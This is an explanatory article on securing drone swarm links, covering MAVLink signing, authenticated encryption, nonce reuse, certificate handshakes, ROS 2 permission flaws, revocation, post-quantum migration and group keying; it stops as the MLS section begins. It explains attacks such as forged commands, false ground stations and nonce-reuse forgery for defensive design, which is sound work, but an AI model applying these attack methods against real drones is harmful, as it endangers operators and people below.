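PX4 leaves signing off by default, and how to switch it on depends on the software version. PX4's documentation describes a reworked signing function that first appears in version 1.18, which the development notes list as in beta testing. The release notes label version 1.17 as stable, so a builder who installs the stable release and follows the current signing instructions may find nothing to switch on. According to PX4's hardening guide, auditors reviewed the signing protocol when it was drafted, but nobody has audited PX4's implementation.

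### How authenticated encryption works

Encryption that hides messages without a tag is not enough. Dixit, Ananthapadmanabhan and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Cipher for Enhancing MAVLink Security*, added several ciphers to MAVLink that encrypt only the payload. They left the header readable because the receiver needs it to identify the type of message. Each cipher generates a keystream, a string of random-looking bits, and combines it with the payload bit by bit:

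ciphertext = payload ⊕ keystream

The receiver decrypts the payload by applying the same keystream again, so flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the decrypted payload. An attacker who can guess what a command contains can change it without knowing the key, and anyone can recompute the checksum. Dixit and colleagues' encryption therefore has to be used with MAVLink signing, which would detect the change.

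Authenticated encryption encrypts and authenticates a message in one operation. Its inputs are the secret key, the payload, the header and a nonce, which is a number the sender must use only once with that key. The output is a ciphertext as long as the payload, plus a tag that is usually 16 bytes. The tag also covers the header, which stays unencrypted, so a relay can read the destination address but can't change it undetected. The receiver checks the tag and, if it is wrong, discards the whole message.

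The three main methods differ in how they produce the ciphertext and the tag.

**AES-GCM** uses the cipher AES, which scrambles blocks of 16 bytes under a key. The sender joins the nonce N to a counter, encrypts the result and uses it as keystream. With P_i and C_i as the i-th blocks of payload and ciphertext:

C_i = P_i ⊕ AES_K(N ‖ i + 1)

T = GHASH_H(header, C) ⊕ AES_K(N ‖ 1)

GHASH treats the header and ciphertext as the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluates it at a secret value H, which depends only on the key. The last term masks the result so the tag T doesn't reveal H.

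**ChaCha20-Poly1305** needs no special hardware to run fast. ChaCha20 fills sixteen 32-bit words with a constant, a 256-bit key, a counter and a 96-bit nonce. It mixes them in 20 rounds of addition, rotation and ⊕, then adds the starting values, which gives 64 bytes of keystream. The first block of keystream supplies two secret numbers, r and s, for the tag. Starting from h = 0, Poly1305 takes in the header and ciphertext 16 bytes at a time:

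h = (h + m_i) × r mod (2^130 − 5)

Adding s to the final h gives the tag.

**Ascon**, which the US standards institute NIST standardised in 2025 for small devices, encrypts and authenticates with a single mechanism. It loads the key and nonce into a 320-bit state and scrambles that state. It then mixes in the header, followed by the payload block by block, reading out ciphertext and scrambling the state as it goes. Finally, it mixes in the key again and reads out the tag. Ascon needs little memory or circuitry, which makes it attractive for the simplest microcontrollers.

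In *Confidential and authenticated communications in a large fixed-wing UAV swarm*, Thompson (2016) studied such methods for the Naval Postgraduate School's 50-drone system. He included two forms of AES because the National Security Agency had authorised it, but he preferred ChaCha20-Poly1305 unless the swarm handled classified data. Galois' *Secure pprzlink* describes a version of the message link for Paparazzi, another open-source autopilot, with ChaCha20 and Poly1305 built in.

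### The number that must never repeat

If a sender encrypts two payloads with the same key and nonce, AES-GCM and ChaCha20 produce the same keystream both times. An eavesdropper can then combine the two ciphertexts, and the keystream cancels out:

C ⊕ C′ = P ⊕ P′

Status reports follow a fixed format and change little from one second to the next, so someone who knows or guesses one report can read the other.

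With AES-GCM, a repeated nonce also endangers authentication. The two tags share the same mask, which also cancels out and leaves an equation that the attacker can solve for a few candidate values of H. Since H changes only when the key does, the attacker can then alter other messages in transit and give them valid tags. Poly1305 uses a new r and s for each nonce, so a repeat endangers only the messages with that nonce. A repeat in Ascon reveals less, mainly whether two messages begin alike and how they differ in the first block where they diverge. All three methods still require a nonce that never repeats.

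A swarm can easily break this requirement. If 50 drones share a key and each numbers its messages from 1, they will use every nonce 50 times. Including each drone's ID in the nonce solves that. A pulled battery is a problem here, as it is for timestamps, because a counter that restarts from 1 under the old key repeats the nonces from the last flight. With MAVLink signing, a restart may let an attacker replay a genuine command, but with AES-GCM it may let them forge new ones.

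The usual remedy is a new session key after every restart, so that the counter can safely start again. Random nonces also work if the drone has a good source of randomness. Fifty drones that each send 12 messages a second would take about 83 days of continuous flight to send 2^32 messages, and by then the chance that any two 96-bit nonces match is about one in nine billion. But the sender has to transmit all 12 bytes of a random nonce, while a counter that both sides track may need only two bytes, and sometimes fewer.

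### Protecting one hop or the whole path

Radios can encrypt everything they carry. Shelby notes that the SiK radios on many hobby drones can use AES with a 128-bit key, although every radio in the network shares one fixed key. This hides message types and addresses along with the contents. But the encryption covers only the link between one radio and the next, so a compromised relay, such as the base station in the 5G experiment, can still alter commands. The MAVLink message is also unencrypted on the cable between the radio and the autopilot.

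Protecting the whole path means protecting each message from the ground station's computer to the drone that will carry out the command. A virtual private network (VPN), which wraps ordinary network traffic in authenticated encryption, can do this between two computers. It works well over Wi-Fi or a mobile network, but the bytes it adds take up scarce capacity on a slow telemetry radio. In *MAVLInk encryption*, a PX4 forum thread, Ajeet asked why the MAVLink protocol has no encryption of its own. Someone replied that this overhead is one reason there is no common solution, that the MAVLink team doesn't have the expertise to write, validate or maintain one, and that one would probably never be made. Leaving encryption out is defensible, since badly made encryption can be worse than none, but each builder must then choose and combine the parts.

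Rebolo and colleagues authenticate MAVLink messages without changing the autopilot or the ground station software. A small program at each end wraps every outgoing message in their authenticated format and unwraps every incoming one. They leave encryption to the underlying radio or network, so a relay that decrypts the traffic could read a command but not alter it. This is probably a sensible compromise for many swarms, because a forged command usually does more harm than an overheard one.

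MAVLink signing can also cover the whole path, but a PX4 autopilot that forwards messages between links drops those that aren't signed with its own key, apart from the exempt types. A drone whose autopilot relays commands must therefore hold the key that signs them, and an attacker who compromises that drone can forge commands for the drones it relays to. Letting the radios forward the traffic avoids this, because a radio can pass on a signed message without holding the MAVLink key.

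Neither arrangement helps if the attacker has captured the ground station. Rebolo and colleagues say that military radios encrypt well but can't stop a captured station from sending unauthorised commands.

### What protection costs

Sharifi and colleagues write that few operators use MAVLink signing and attribute this to hardware and performance limits. Lee, Hwang and colleagues also blame "significant computational overhead" in *Performance Analysis of Signing Algorithms and Integrity Enhancement Techniques for MAVLink*, but their measurements hardly support that. Checking an HMAC took 1.4 microseconds, and checking a Poly1305 tag took 0.67. However, they ran PX4 in simulation on Ubuntu, and a flight controller is much slower than a desktop computer. Barker noted in 2024 that most new boards supported by ArduPilot still used a processor released in 2011.

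The tests on small hardware are therefore more useful. In *Analysis of Selected Cryptographic Algorithms for Data Transmission in Airborne Networks*, Baliński, Śniatała and colleagues used an ESP32, a cheap microcontroller running at 240 MHz. Dixit and colleagues used a real drone with a Cube Orange+ flight controller running ArduPilot. *AQUILA* (2025) describes a link that uses QUIC, an encrypted internet protocol, with software on the drone's onboard computer. The ESP32 times per message are calculated from the published times per byte.

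| Test | Set-up | What it measured | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baliński and colleagues | ESP32 | ChaCha20-Poly1305, encrypting 16 or 128 bytes | 28 or 68 microseconds |
| Baliński and colleagues | ESP32 | Ascon-128, encrypting 16 or 128 bytes | 37 or 106 microseconds |
| Rebolo and colleagues | Laptops and a tablet, software in Python | All processing of one message, including HMAC | 1.0 to 2.7 milliseconds |
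| Dixit and colleagues | Drone with Cube Orange+ | Their own cipher, MAVShield, without a tag of its own | 2.9% more processor load, 5.7% more battery power |
| *AQUILA* | Onboard computer | Whole link program while sending 1080p video | 14% to 19% of one processor core |

Ascon-128 is an older variant that handles 8 bytes at a time. The NIST standard handles 16, so it may be faster than these figures suggest. For AES-GCM, *Hybrid MAC Protocol with Integrated Multi-Layered Security for Resource-Constrained UAV Swarm Communications* (2025) reports 1.6 milliseconds for 256 bytes on a similar chip. That is about twelve times as long per byte as ChaCha20-Poly1305 took on the ESP32, but the two teams used different software, so this isn't a fair comparison of the ciphers. Tüfekci and colleagues, whose test Rebolo and colleagues summarise, compared several methods on a Raspberry Pi 4 connected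 to a Pixhawk flight controller. ChaCha20-Poly1305 was again the fastest, although a form of AES put less load on the processor.

Dixit and colleagues' figure for battery power is hard to interpret. A flying drone's motors use nearly all of its power, so the little extra computation needed for encryption shouldn't shorten a flight by anything close to 5.7%. MAVShield's low overhead isn't a good reason to use it. Its designers call it secure because its output passed standard tests of randomness, but a good cipher's output would pass those tests even if its key were public. AES and ChaCha20 had somewhat higher overhead in the same experiment, but cryptographers have tried to break both for many years.

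Software quality can matter more than the choice of method. Rebolo and colleagues' Python program took roughly a thousand times as long per message as Lee and colleagues' code took to check an HMAC, though it also did more. Its processing time of 2.6 milliseconds is about a third of the 8 milliseconds that one of their messages took over Wi-Fi, which suggests a larger share of the total delay than the less than 0.1% they report. An earlier version of PX4 also did unnecessary work, hashing every outgoing message even when signing was off. Its developers fixed this when they reworked the function in 2026.

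On a slow radio, sending the extra bytes takes much longer than encrypting the message. A 12-byte nonce and a 16-byte tag take 11.7 milliseconds to send at 19.2 kbit/s, about 400 times as long as the ESP32 needed to encrypt a short message. MAVLink's 13 bytes take 5.4 milliseconds. If each of 50 drones broadcasts its position ten times a second, the 28 extra bytes add up to 112 kbit/s, which Wi-Fi can easily carry but which exceeds the total capacity of many telemetry radios. A post-quantum signature, which should withstand future quantum computers, would add far more bytes. A reply in the ArduPilot forum thread *Post-quantum authentication for MAVLink C2* calls adding 4 kilobytes to every message untenable for most uses.

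## Two-way authentication with certificates

An authentication tag works only between parties that already share a secret key. Operators can load keys over a cable, but a swarm of 50 drones and one ground station would need 1,275 keys if every pair had its own, and each replacement drone would need 50 more. Certificates avoid this by letting two drones that have never exchanged a message agree on a fresh key by radio. Each drone proves its identity to the other before either trusts what it receives, a process called mutual authentication.

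### From manufacture to first contact

Suppose drones 17 and 32 belong to the same swarm and first meet in the air. Well before then, each drone gets a private key and the matching public key. Ideally, the drone generates both keys itself and only the public key leaves it. In Rebolo and colleagues' system, the certificate authority generates the keys and the operators copy them to the drones. This is simpler and doesn't depend on a cheap drone producing good random numbers, but anyone who intercepts a drone's private key can pose as that drone.

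Using one key for a whole product line would be much worse than giving each robot its own. According to *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026), Boston Dynamics gives each Spot robot its own keys, while Unitree robots have had credential flaws that affect entire fleets.

Before the mission, the operators gather the drones in a secure place, and the certificate authority signs a certificate for each one:

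cert_17 = ("drone 17", public key, serial number, valid from, valid until, authority's signature over all of these)

Each drone also stores the authority's public key.

Once the two drones are within range, they create a shared secret with a Diffie-Hellman exchange. Both know a prime number p and a base g. Drone 17 picks a random number a, drone 32 picks b, and they send each other these values:

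A = g^a mod p

B = g^b mod p

"Mod p" means the remainder after dividing by p. Drone 17 then computes B^a mod p, drone 32 computes A^b mod p, and both get the same secret, s = g^(ab) mod p. With p = 23, g = 5, a = 6 and b = 15, they send 8 and 19, and both get 2. With numbers this small, an eavesdropper could find a and b by trying every possibility, but not with numbers hundreds of digits long. Most drone designs use a variant based on elliptic curves, which needs only about 32 to 64 bytes for each value.

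The exchange doesn't show who sent A and B, so each drone sends its certificate and signs a record of the exchange, including both values, both names and the algorithms offered. The other drone checks this signature with the public key in the certificate, then checks the certificate. Rebolo and colleagues accept a certificate only if the authority's signature is valid, the certificate has not expired, and the name and network address match the expected partner. The serial number must also not appear on a current list of revoked certificates.

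Finally, both drones put the secret through a key derivation function (KDF), which produces one session key for each direction:

K(17→32), K(32→17) = KDF(s, record of the exchange)

Each then sends a tag made with its new key, which confirms that they got the same result.

| Step | What it proves or provides | Attack that succeeds without it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate key pair for each drone | Only drone 17 can sign as drone 17 | Whoever extracts one drone's key can pose as all of them |
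| Certificate | The authority has tied this public key to drone 17 | An attacker makes a new key pair and calls it drone 17 |
| Fresh Diffie-Hellman values | This session has its own secret | A thief who later steals a long-term key decrypts recorded traffic |
| Signature over the whole exchange | The key's holder is taking part now, and both sides saw the same messages | An attacker in the middle substitutes their own values or strikes the stronger algorithms off the list |
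| Certificate checks | The certificate is current and belongs to the expected partner | A captured drone rejoins after revocation, or a camera drone poses as the ground station |
| Separate session key for each direction | A message is valid in only one direction | An attacker sends drone 17 its own messages as if they came from drone 32 |

Without signatures, an attacker between two drones can run one Diffie-Hellman exchange with each of them. The link appears encrypted from both ends, but the attacker decrypts every message, changes it at will and re-encrypts it for the other drone.

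The signatures should also cover the drones' names. Suppose each drone signs only the two random values. A hostile member with a valid certificate can then replace drone 17's certificate and signature with its own. It doesn't learn the session key, but drone 32 believes that everything drone 17 sends comes from the hostile member. If drone 17 reports that it is low on battery, drone 32 may take over the wrong drone's task.

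Fresh Diffie-Hellman values provide forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys cannot use them to read earlier messages. *Security and Performance Considerations in ROS 2* (2018) concluded that the handshake in a widely used robot framework lacked this property, and recommended never using Diffie-Hellman values as long-term keys. The advice is sound, but the criticism may have been too strong, because one of the two methods the paper lists is meant to use temporary values.

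Rebolo and colleagues' nodes derive their shared secret from "their key pairs", which suggests they use the long-term keys in the certificates. When a session key nears expiry, the nodes combine the same secret with a new 4-byte random number. A thief who has the secret and hears that number can also compute the new key, so renewal doesn't end the thief's access. Exposure of old messages is less of a concern, since these keys only make tags and the radio handles encryption.

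### A false ground station

A web browser normally checks a site's certificate, but the site doesn't ask the browser for one. If a swarm uses the same arrangement, with the ground station as the browser and the drones as the sites, the ground station will verify the identity of each drone it contacts, but the drones won't verify who is connecting to them.

If the ground station doesn't have to prove its identity, an attacker can set up a false one, complete the Diffie-Hellman exchange with drone 17 and derive a valid session key. Drone 17 then obeys the attacker's commands because each one has a valid tag. The encryption also hides these commands from the real operators. Second-generation mobile phones had the same gap. The phone proved its identity to the network, but the network didn't prove its identity to the phone, so attackers could set up false base stations.

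If drones check the station's identity but neither the station nor the other drones check theirs, a false drone can join the swarm. In the 2015 swarm, a false drone could then have become the leader just by reporting a high altitude.

### Certificates that limit commands

If a certificate contains only a name, drone 32 can use it to check that it is talking to drone 17, but not whether drone 17 may order it to land. Designers can add signed permissions to cover this, and ROS 2 (the second generation of the Robot Operating System, a common software framework for robots) has a ready-made way to do it.

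A ROS robot runs many small programs called nodes. A node publishes messages to a named channel, called a topic, and every node that subscribes to the topic receives them. In ROS 1, the first generation, any node that reached the network could publish anything. ROS 2 uses an industrial messaging standard called DDS. According to *Robot Operating System 2* (2022), the DDS security layer authenticates participants with public keys, controls what they can access, and encrypts messages with AES-GCM. The owner has to switch this layer on.

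According to *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2022), the permissions come in two files that the certificate authority signs. A governance file sets rules for the whole network, such as whether other participants may join. A permission file lists the topics that one participant may publish or subscribe to. A camera drone's file might let it publish video and its position but not landing commands. The drone can't extend its own permissions, because any change would invalidate the authority's signature.

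In *Cyber Security Testing of the Robot Operating System in Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Sandoval (2018), at the Naval Postgraduate School, tested ROS 2 security on three simulated quadcopters that ran PX4 and flew a reconnaissance route. The attacks used a rogue node to shut off a drone's motors, or forged messages to make it land or climb. Sandoval ran each attack ten times against each drone in three set-ups: ROS 1 alone, ROS 1 with a software bridge to ROS 2, and the bridge with ROS 2 security on. All 90 attacks failed with security on, while all 180 succeeded in the other two set-ups. The drones whose motors stopped fell at once.

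The failed attacks still slowed the secured mission, which took 2 minutes 34 seconds on average without an attack and about 3 minutes under attack. Sandoval thinks the bridge was the main cause, but it was also running during the shorter missions, so it can't explain the difference by itself. Rejecting repeated requests probably took up processing time. The drones, the ground station software and the simulator all shared one laptop, so real aircraft might slow down much less. With ROS 1 alone and no attack, the mission took 2 minutes 30 seconds, four seconds less than with the bridge and security. Individual runs varied by up to 27 seconds, so that difference could be chance.

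Sandoval tested only links between the drones and the ground station, not those between drones, and the attacker had no valid certificate. Sandoval also reports a little evidence from real vehicles. In an Army demonstration in April 2018 with two kinds of uncrewed ground vehicle, a man-in-the-middle attack worked against a ROS 1 program but failed against the ROS 2 version.

An attacker who already controls a robot in the group is harder to stop than an outsider. Deng and colleagues assumed that the attacker had full control of one robot, including its certificates, and found four flaws that let the attacker bypass the permissions. The attacker could send messages on forbidden topics, read confidential messages, and learn how the owner had configured the security. In tests with simulated and physical robots, a single malicious robot could shut down the whole system or mislead other robots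 into crashing.

Xia, Gao and Shi (2025), in *Investigating Security Threats in Multi-Tenant ROS 2 Systems*, found further weaknesses, including some in the kind of bridge that Sandoval used. The ROS 1 side has no protection, so an attacker who reaches it can publish through the bridge to protected ROS 2 topics. ROS 2 also stores a private key, a certificate and a permission file together in a bundle that other robots can use, so an attacker who controls one privileged robot can copy its bundle to the rest. Subscribers cannot identify which node published a message, so a drone that listens for landing commands will accept one from anybody allowed to publish on that topic.

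An attacker can get malicious code onto a drone without capturing it, for example through packages from outside developers. Xia and colleagues examined 54 open-source ROS 2 projects and found that 45 used such packages.

Rebolo and colleagues separate identity from authority. The certificate authority vouches for who a node is, and the commander signs a second document, called a credential, for each link:

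credential = (link type, sender's public key, receiver's public key, permitted operations, issue time, expiry time, commander's signature)

The receiver checks every message against the operations the sender's credential permits, so a ground station with a monitoring credential can watch a drone but not steer it. This limits what a captured ground station can do. It also lets the commander transfer control without a new handshake, by giving one station a credential that includes control and downgrading the other's. Over Wi-Fi, the transfer took 49 to 87 milliseconds, compared with 275 to 304 milliseconds for revoking the old credential and opening a new session. When the commander's link ran over a tactical radio, both methods took one to two seconds.

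### Fifty milliseconds and a hundred attacks

*DRONEGUARD* (2026), from Istanbul Technical University, describes a certificate system designed for swarms. The ground station acts as the certificate authority and appoints group leaders, who issue group certificates to the drones under them. Any two drones can then check each other's certificates and use elliptic-curve Diffie-Hellman to agree on a session key for encrypting their traffic. In a network simulation that assumed computers similar to a Raspberry Pi 4, two drones completed the handshake in 50 milliseconds, and none of 100 attack trials succeeded.

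At that speed, a leader could complete handshakes with 49 drones in about 2.5 seconds. If every pair in a swarm of 50 needed a session, the 1,225 handshakes would take about a minute, done one after another. Rebolo and colleagues tested a slower radio, on which opening a session took 16 seconds. At that rate, the leader's 49 handshakes would take 13 minutes. These delays are one reason to do the handshakes before takeoff, or to have the leader hand out a group key afterwards.

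The 100 failed attacks are weaker evidence. Even if they were a random sample of the attacks a swarm will face, they would be consistent with a success rate as high as 3%, and real attackers don't choose at random. If the protocol leaves a name out of a signature, an attack that exploits the omission will work every time, no matter how often other attacks have failed. A simulation like this can show that the protocol stops the attacks its designers thought of, and roughly how long the handshake takes, but it can't rule out other attacks. It also leaves out faults in real radios and flight software.

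If leaders can issue certificates, drones can join without contacting the ground station. However, anyone who obtains a leader's private key can also issue certificates, and might fill the group with drones that don't exist.

### Lighter schemes without certificates

Many researchers consider certificates too demanding for small drones and propose replacing them with shared secrets or hardware fingerprints. Han, Al Nuaimi and colleagues (2024) describe one of the clearer designs in *Scalable Authenticated Communication in Drone Swarm Environment*. Each drone has a function that turns a number, called a challenge, into a response that only that drone can produce.

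Before takeoff, the ground station sends every drone the same challenge C over a protected connection. Each drone returns its response R = F(C), from which the station computes a secret for that drone:

k = KDF(swarm, leader, drone, R)

The station gives the leader a list of all these secrets. During flight, the leader broadcasts C and a random number N1. A member recomputes its response and its secret k, picks its own random number N2, and replies with a tag on both numbers. The leader checks the tag against its list, and both derive a session key from k, N1 and N2. The leader then sends a tag made with that session key, which proves to the member that the leader also has k.

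This scheme provides mutual authentication without certificates or contact with the ground station. Han and colleagues calculate that it takes 14 to 20 times less computation than designs with certificates. That could matter to a leader with hundreds of members, though each member saves the time only once per session.

The drawback of this saving is that the leader's list contains every member's secret, so whoever steals it can pose as the leader or as any member. N1 and N2 travel unencrypted, so a thief who also recorded the traffic can work out the session keys for the whole mission. With certificates and fresh Diffie-Hellman values, the same theft would expose only the leader's own private key and the sessions still open. Members also can't check each other directly, so when one broadcasts to the group, the leader has to verify the sender and sign an approval before the others act on the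 message.

Han and colleagues criticise an earlier lightweight scheme in which drones make their keys from shared secret values, because anyone who obtains those values can compute the key between chosen targets. Hardware fingerprints have failed too. For some types of circuit, researchers have recorded enough challenges and responses to train software that predicts the rest, which an attacker can use to impersonate the device. Some drone schemes, including one that Rebolo and colleagues review, generate keys with Chebyshev polynomials, a tool from chaos theory. Cryptographers broke an early encryption system of this kind in 2005. Later versions use different arithmetic, so the break doesn't necessarily apply to them, but they have been studied much less than Diffie-Hellman.

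Designers of authentication schemes often support them with formal verification, in which software searches for any sequence of messages that breaks a stated goal. *Securing Cross-Domain Internet of Drones* (2025) uses a program called ProVerif to check a handshake that combines radio and hardware fingerprints. The paper assumes an attacker who can read, change and replay every message, start any number of sessions, and capture a drone to copy its memory.

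Model checking is a good way to find errors in the order or content of messages, which people easily miss. The standard example is the Needham-Schroeder protocol of 1978. In 1995, Gavin Lowe found that one of its messages lacked the sender's name, which allowed an attacker to pose as someone else. He used a model checker to show that adding the name prevented the attack.

But designers usually set up tools of this kind to treat encryption and signatures as unbreakable and fingerprints as impossible to copy. The tools don't detect a weak cipher, a predictable random number or a mistake in the program that runs on the drone. Deng and colleagues got closer to real software by building their model from ROS 2's source code, which is how they found the four flaws. Rebolo and colleagues describe their own security analysis as informal.

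### Revocation without a server

When someone captures a drone, its certificate and signatures remain valid. The other drones need to be told to stop trusting it, but they may be out of reach of any server.

Rebolo and colleagues' scheme spreads certificate revocations from drone to drone. The certificate authority signs a new list of the serial numbers of revoked certificates, and the commander broadcasts it. Each node that receives the list checks its signature and date, replaces its older copy, rebroadcasts the new one and ends any session with a node whose certificate is on the list. No relay can alter the list undetected, but an attacker can block it, and drones out of radio contact with the rest will miss it.

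Each revocation list has an expiry date to limit the damage from a missed update, and a node with no current list accepts no certificates. If a list is valid for two hours, a drone that misses the next one will accept the captured drone's certificate for up to two hours. After that, it can't open a session with anyone, including its own operators. An attacker who can jam the updates for long enough can therefore cause a loss of control without any key. A longer validity period reduces that risk but gives an attacker more time to use a captured drone.

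Certificates themselves can also expire quickly. For a two-hour mission, the authority can issue certificates valid for three hours, so a stolen key becomes useless soon after the mission even if no revocation message arrives. This suits swarms that return to base between flights. Han and colleagues' keys likewise expire when the mission ends. The clock is again the weak point, because a drone that restarts with an old date may accept an expired certificate. A delayed launch may also cause genuine drones' certificates to expire in the air. Renewing them in flight requires contact with the authority, which should stay offline.

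*P3CDA* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a cryptographic accumulator, a short value that stands for a whole list of members. A drone can prove it is on the list without anyone sending the list, and operators can still trace and revoke a malicious drone. This could save airtime in a large swarm, but drones generally still need to learn the new value after a revocation.

ROS 2 was late to deal with this problem. Sabouri notes that one of the flaws Deng and colleagues found let a compromised node keep its access after revocation. According to their project page, *secure sros2*, the developers added certificate revocation to the development version in July 2022. Even so, Xia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that an administrator must either wait for a bundle to expire or update the security files on every device and restart the nodes. Operators would not want to restart a drone's flight software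 in mid-air.

### The move to post-quantum algorithms

A large enough quantum computer could break Diffie-Hellman and the signatures that drones use today. It would weaken AES and authentication tags with long keys much less, so the handshake most needs replacing. NIST has published replacements, including ML-KEM for agreeing on a secret and ML-DSA for signatures.

Replacing the key exchange can be more urgent than replacing the signatures, because an eavesdropper can record a handshake now and decrypt the traffic years later. This matters for reconnaissance video but hardly at all for a "land now" command. An attacker who later breaks the signature algorithm cannot forge a command for a flight that is already over. Replacing signatures becomes urgent when the drones, or the authority's public key built into them, will still be in service once someone can break the old algorithms.

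Post-quantum signatures are also large. A signature from ML-DSA-87, the strongest variant of ML-DSA, is 4,627 bytes long, compared with about 64 for an elliptic-curve signature. A MAVLink message can carry at most 255 bytes of payload, so one signature must be split across 19 messages. If the radio loses 5% of messages, all 19 arrive on the first attempt only 38% of the time.

In a handshake, each drone sends its 2,592-byte public key, the authority's signature on its certificate and its own signature on the exchange. For two drones, the total is about 23,700 bytes, which takes nearly 10 seconds to send at 19.2 kbit/s and 50 seconds at 3.8 kbit/s. With elliptic curves, the same items total about 384 bytes and take 0.16 seconds at 19.2 kbit/s. Operators could more than halve the data sent by loading all the certificates onto every drone before takeoff.

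The forum thread *Post-quantum authentication for MAVLink C2* reports another problem with attaching such a signature to the end of a command. The relay program MAVProxy received 4,668 bytes and forwarded only 41, because it rebuilt the MAVLink message and dropped everything after it without an error or a warning. The thread proposes sending the signature in separate MAVLink messages, which relays do forward, and signing only critical commands such as starting the motors. All other traffic would carry a short tag made with a session key from ML-KEM.

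One developer called this a half measure, then suggested protecting the whole session instead. Another pointed out that operators can load secret keys over USB and need no post-quantum handshake. Loading keys over USB is probably the best option for a small swarm that returns to base, because authentication tags made with long random keys should already withstand quantum computers. It is less practical for a large swarm, or one that must change keys in flight.

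Computing power seems to be a smaller obstacle than airtime. The thread's author measured about half a millisecond for one ML-DSA-87 signature, though on a server processor. In *Drones Don't Trust Blindly*, Shamshad, Belguith and Oracevic (2026) ran a complete handshake with ML-DSA on two common flight controllers, the PIX32 and the Pixhawk 6C.

The move to post-quantum cryptography became more urgent in December 2026 for a reason unrelated to quantum computers. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years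 later. They did not name the affected algorithms, so the announcement cannot be used to judge whether any particular drone system is safe.

Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of national security systems to switch faster to quantum-resistant encryption and to make their algorithms easy to replace (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The new algorithms may also have weaknesses. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that no production system used.

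An attacker may try to steer a drone that supports several algorithms towards the weakest. The signature over the whole exchange protects against this if it covers the list of algorithms on offer, but only while the signature algorithm remains secure, so operators must eventually disable old algorithms. Drones also need enough memory for the larger keys and a secure way to receive new software. In *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports the agency's warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. A drone would have this problem if its maker had permanently fixed the authority's public key and the signature algorithm in hardware.

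## Shared keys for a whole swarm

A handshake gives two drones a key of their own, but a drone sends most of its messages to the whole swarm. If every pair in a swarm of 50 has its own key, the swarm needs 1,225 keys. Each drone can easily store its 49 keys, but it would have to encrypt and send every position report 49 times. If each drone reports its position ten times a second, the swarm would send 24,500 messages a second instead of 500.

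When the whole swarm shares one key, a drone only has to send each report once. But a thief who gets that key from one drone can read everything the swarm sends, decrypt any earlier messages they recorded under the same key, and forge messages from any member. The operators can't fix this by sending a new key encrypted with the old one, because the thief could read the new key too. They need a separate secret with each of the 49 remaining drones, and they have to send the new key 49 times, once under each secret.

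Dietz (2022), in *Utilizing the Messaging Layer Security Protocol in a Lossy Communications Aerial Swarm*, describes Sender Keys, a compromise that some chat apps use. Each member makes its own broadcast key and sends it once to every other member over their pairwise links. For 50 drones that takes 2,450 deliveries, after which each message only has to be sent once. Removing a drone takes a lot of work, because it knows everyone's broadcast key and the other 49 have to make and exchange new ones.

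### Clusters

Dividing the swarm into clusters, each with its own key, also reduces the work. If 50 drones form five clusters of ten and one drone leaves, only the nine others in its cluster need a new key.

In *A Secure Group Communication Architecture for Autonomous Unmanned Aerial Vehicle* (2009), Phillips, Mullins and colleagues used a computer simulation to test a design of this kind for the US Air Force. They first published the simulation in 2008. A large Global Hawk drone managed the leaders of the clusters, and each leader managed the small drones below it. In one scenario, drones kept leaving and rejoining to change batteries, which last one to three hours on small aircraft. Compared with a single group key and with plain clusters, the design distributed 55.2% to 94.8% fewer keys and used 55.2% to 87.9% less bandwidth to change them.

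Those savings come partly from clustering and partly from skipping some key changes when a drone joins or leaves. The design relies on an access-control system to keep data away from anyone who isn't currently a member. That system can stop the network from delivering data to a former member, but it can't stop someone with a radio receiver and that drone's old key from listening, so skipping the key changes weakens the swarm's protection. Cluster leaders also have to decrypt and re-encrypt messages that pass between clusters, so a captured leader can alter them.

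### Removing one drone from eight

A key tree puts small groups inside larger ones. In a swarm of eight drones, drones 1 and 2 share a key, and so do 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and 7 and 8. Drones 1–4 share another key, drones 5–8 share their own, and all eight share the key at the top. Each drone knows its own private key and the three above it. The matching public keys are open to everyone, so drone 1 can encrypt a message to the pair 3–4 without being able to decrypt it.

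Now someone captures drone 8, and drone 1 removes it from the group. Drone 8 knew the keys of the pair 7–8, of drones 5–8 and of the whole swarm. Drone 1 marks the first two as blank, which means that nobody may use them, and replaces the third. To do this, it picks a random secret s0, which gives it a new key of its own, and computes three more:

s1 = H(s0), s2 = H(s1), s3 = H(s2)

H is a one-way function, so a drone that has s2 can compute s3 but not s1. The pair 1–2 gets its new key from s1, drones 1–4 get theirs from s2, and the whole swarm gets its new key from s3. Drone 1 then broadcasts four encrypted secrets:

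| Secret | Encrypted to | Drones that can open it |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | Drone 2's own key | 2 |
| s2 | Key of the pair 3–4 | 3 and 4 |
| s3 | Key of the pair 5–6 | 5 and 6 |
| s3 | Drone 7's own key | 7 |

Drone 2 applies H twice to get s3, and drones 3 and 4 apply it once. All seven remaining drones now have s3, and drone 8 can't decrypt any of the four messages. Sending s3 to each drone separately would have taken six encryptions, so the saving here is small, but it grows quickly with the size of the swarm. In a tree without blanks, one drone in a swarm of 50 can give the whole group a new key with 6 encryptions instead of 49, and one in a swarm of 1,024 can do it with 10 instead of 1,023.

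*Securely Scaling Autonomy* (Rochford, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) traces how cryptographers arrived at this method, called TreeKEM. An early group version of Diffie-Hellman passed a value around a ring, and each member added its own secret, so the process took longer with every extra member. Later designs used a tree but required a Diffie-Hellman calculation at each level. With TreeKEM, a receiver does one slow decryption and then a few fast applications of H.

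### Messaging Layer Security

Messaging Layer Security (MLS) is a complete protocol built around such a tree. Barnes, Beurdouche and colleagues specify it as internet standard RFC 9420 in *The Messaging Layer Security (MLS) Protocol*. They designed it for group chats whose members, much like drones in a swarm, may not all be online at once. According to Rochford and colleagues, Leon and Britt reviewed eight protocols for military uncrewed vehicles and judged MLS the most suitable.

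A swarm would use it like this:

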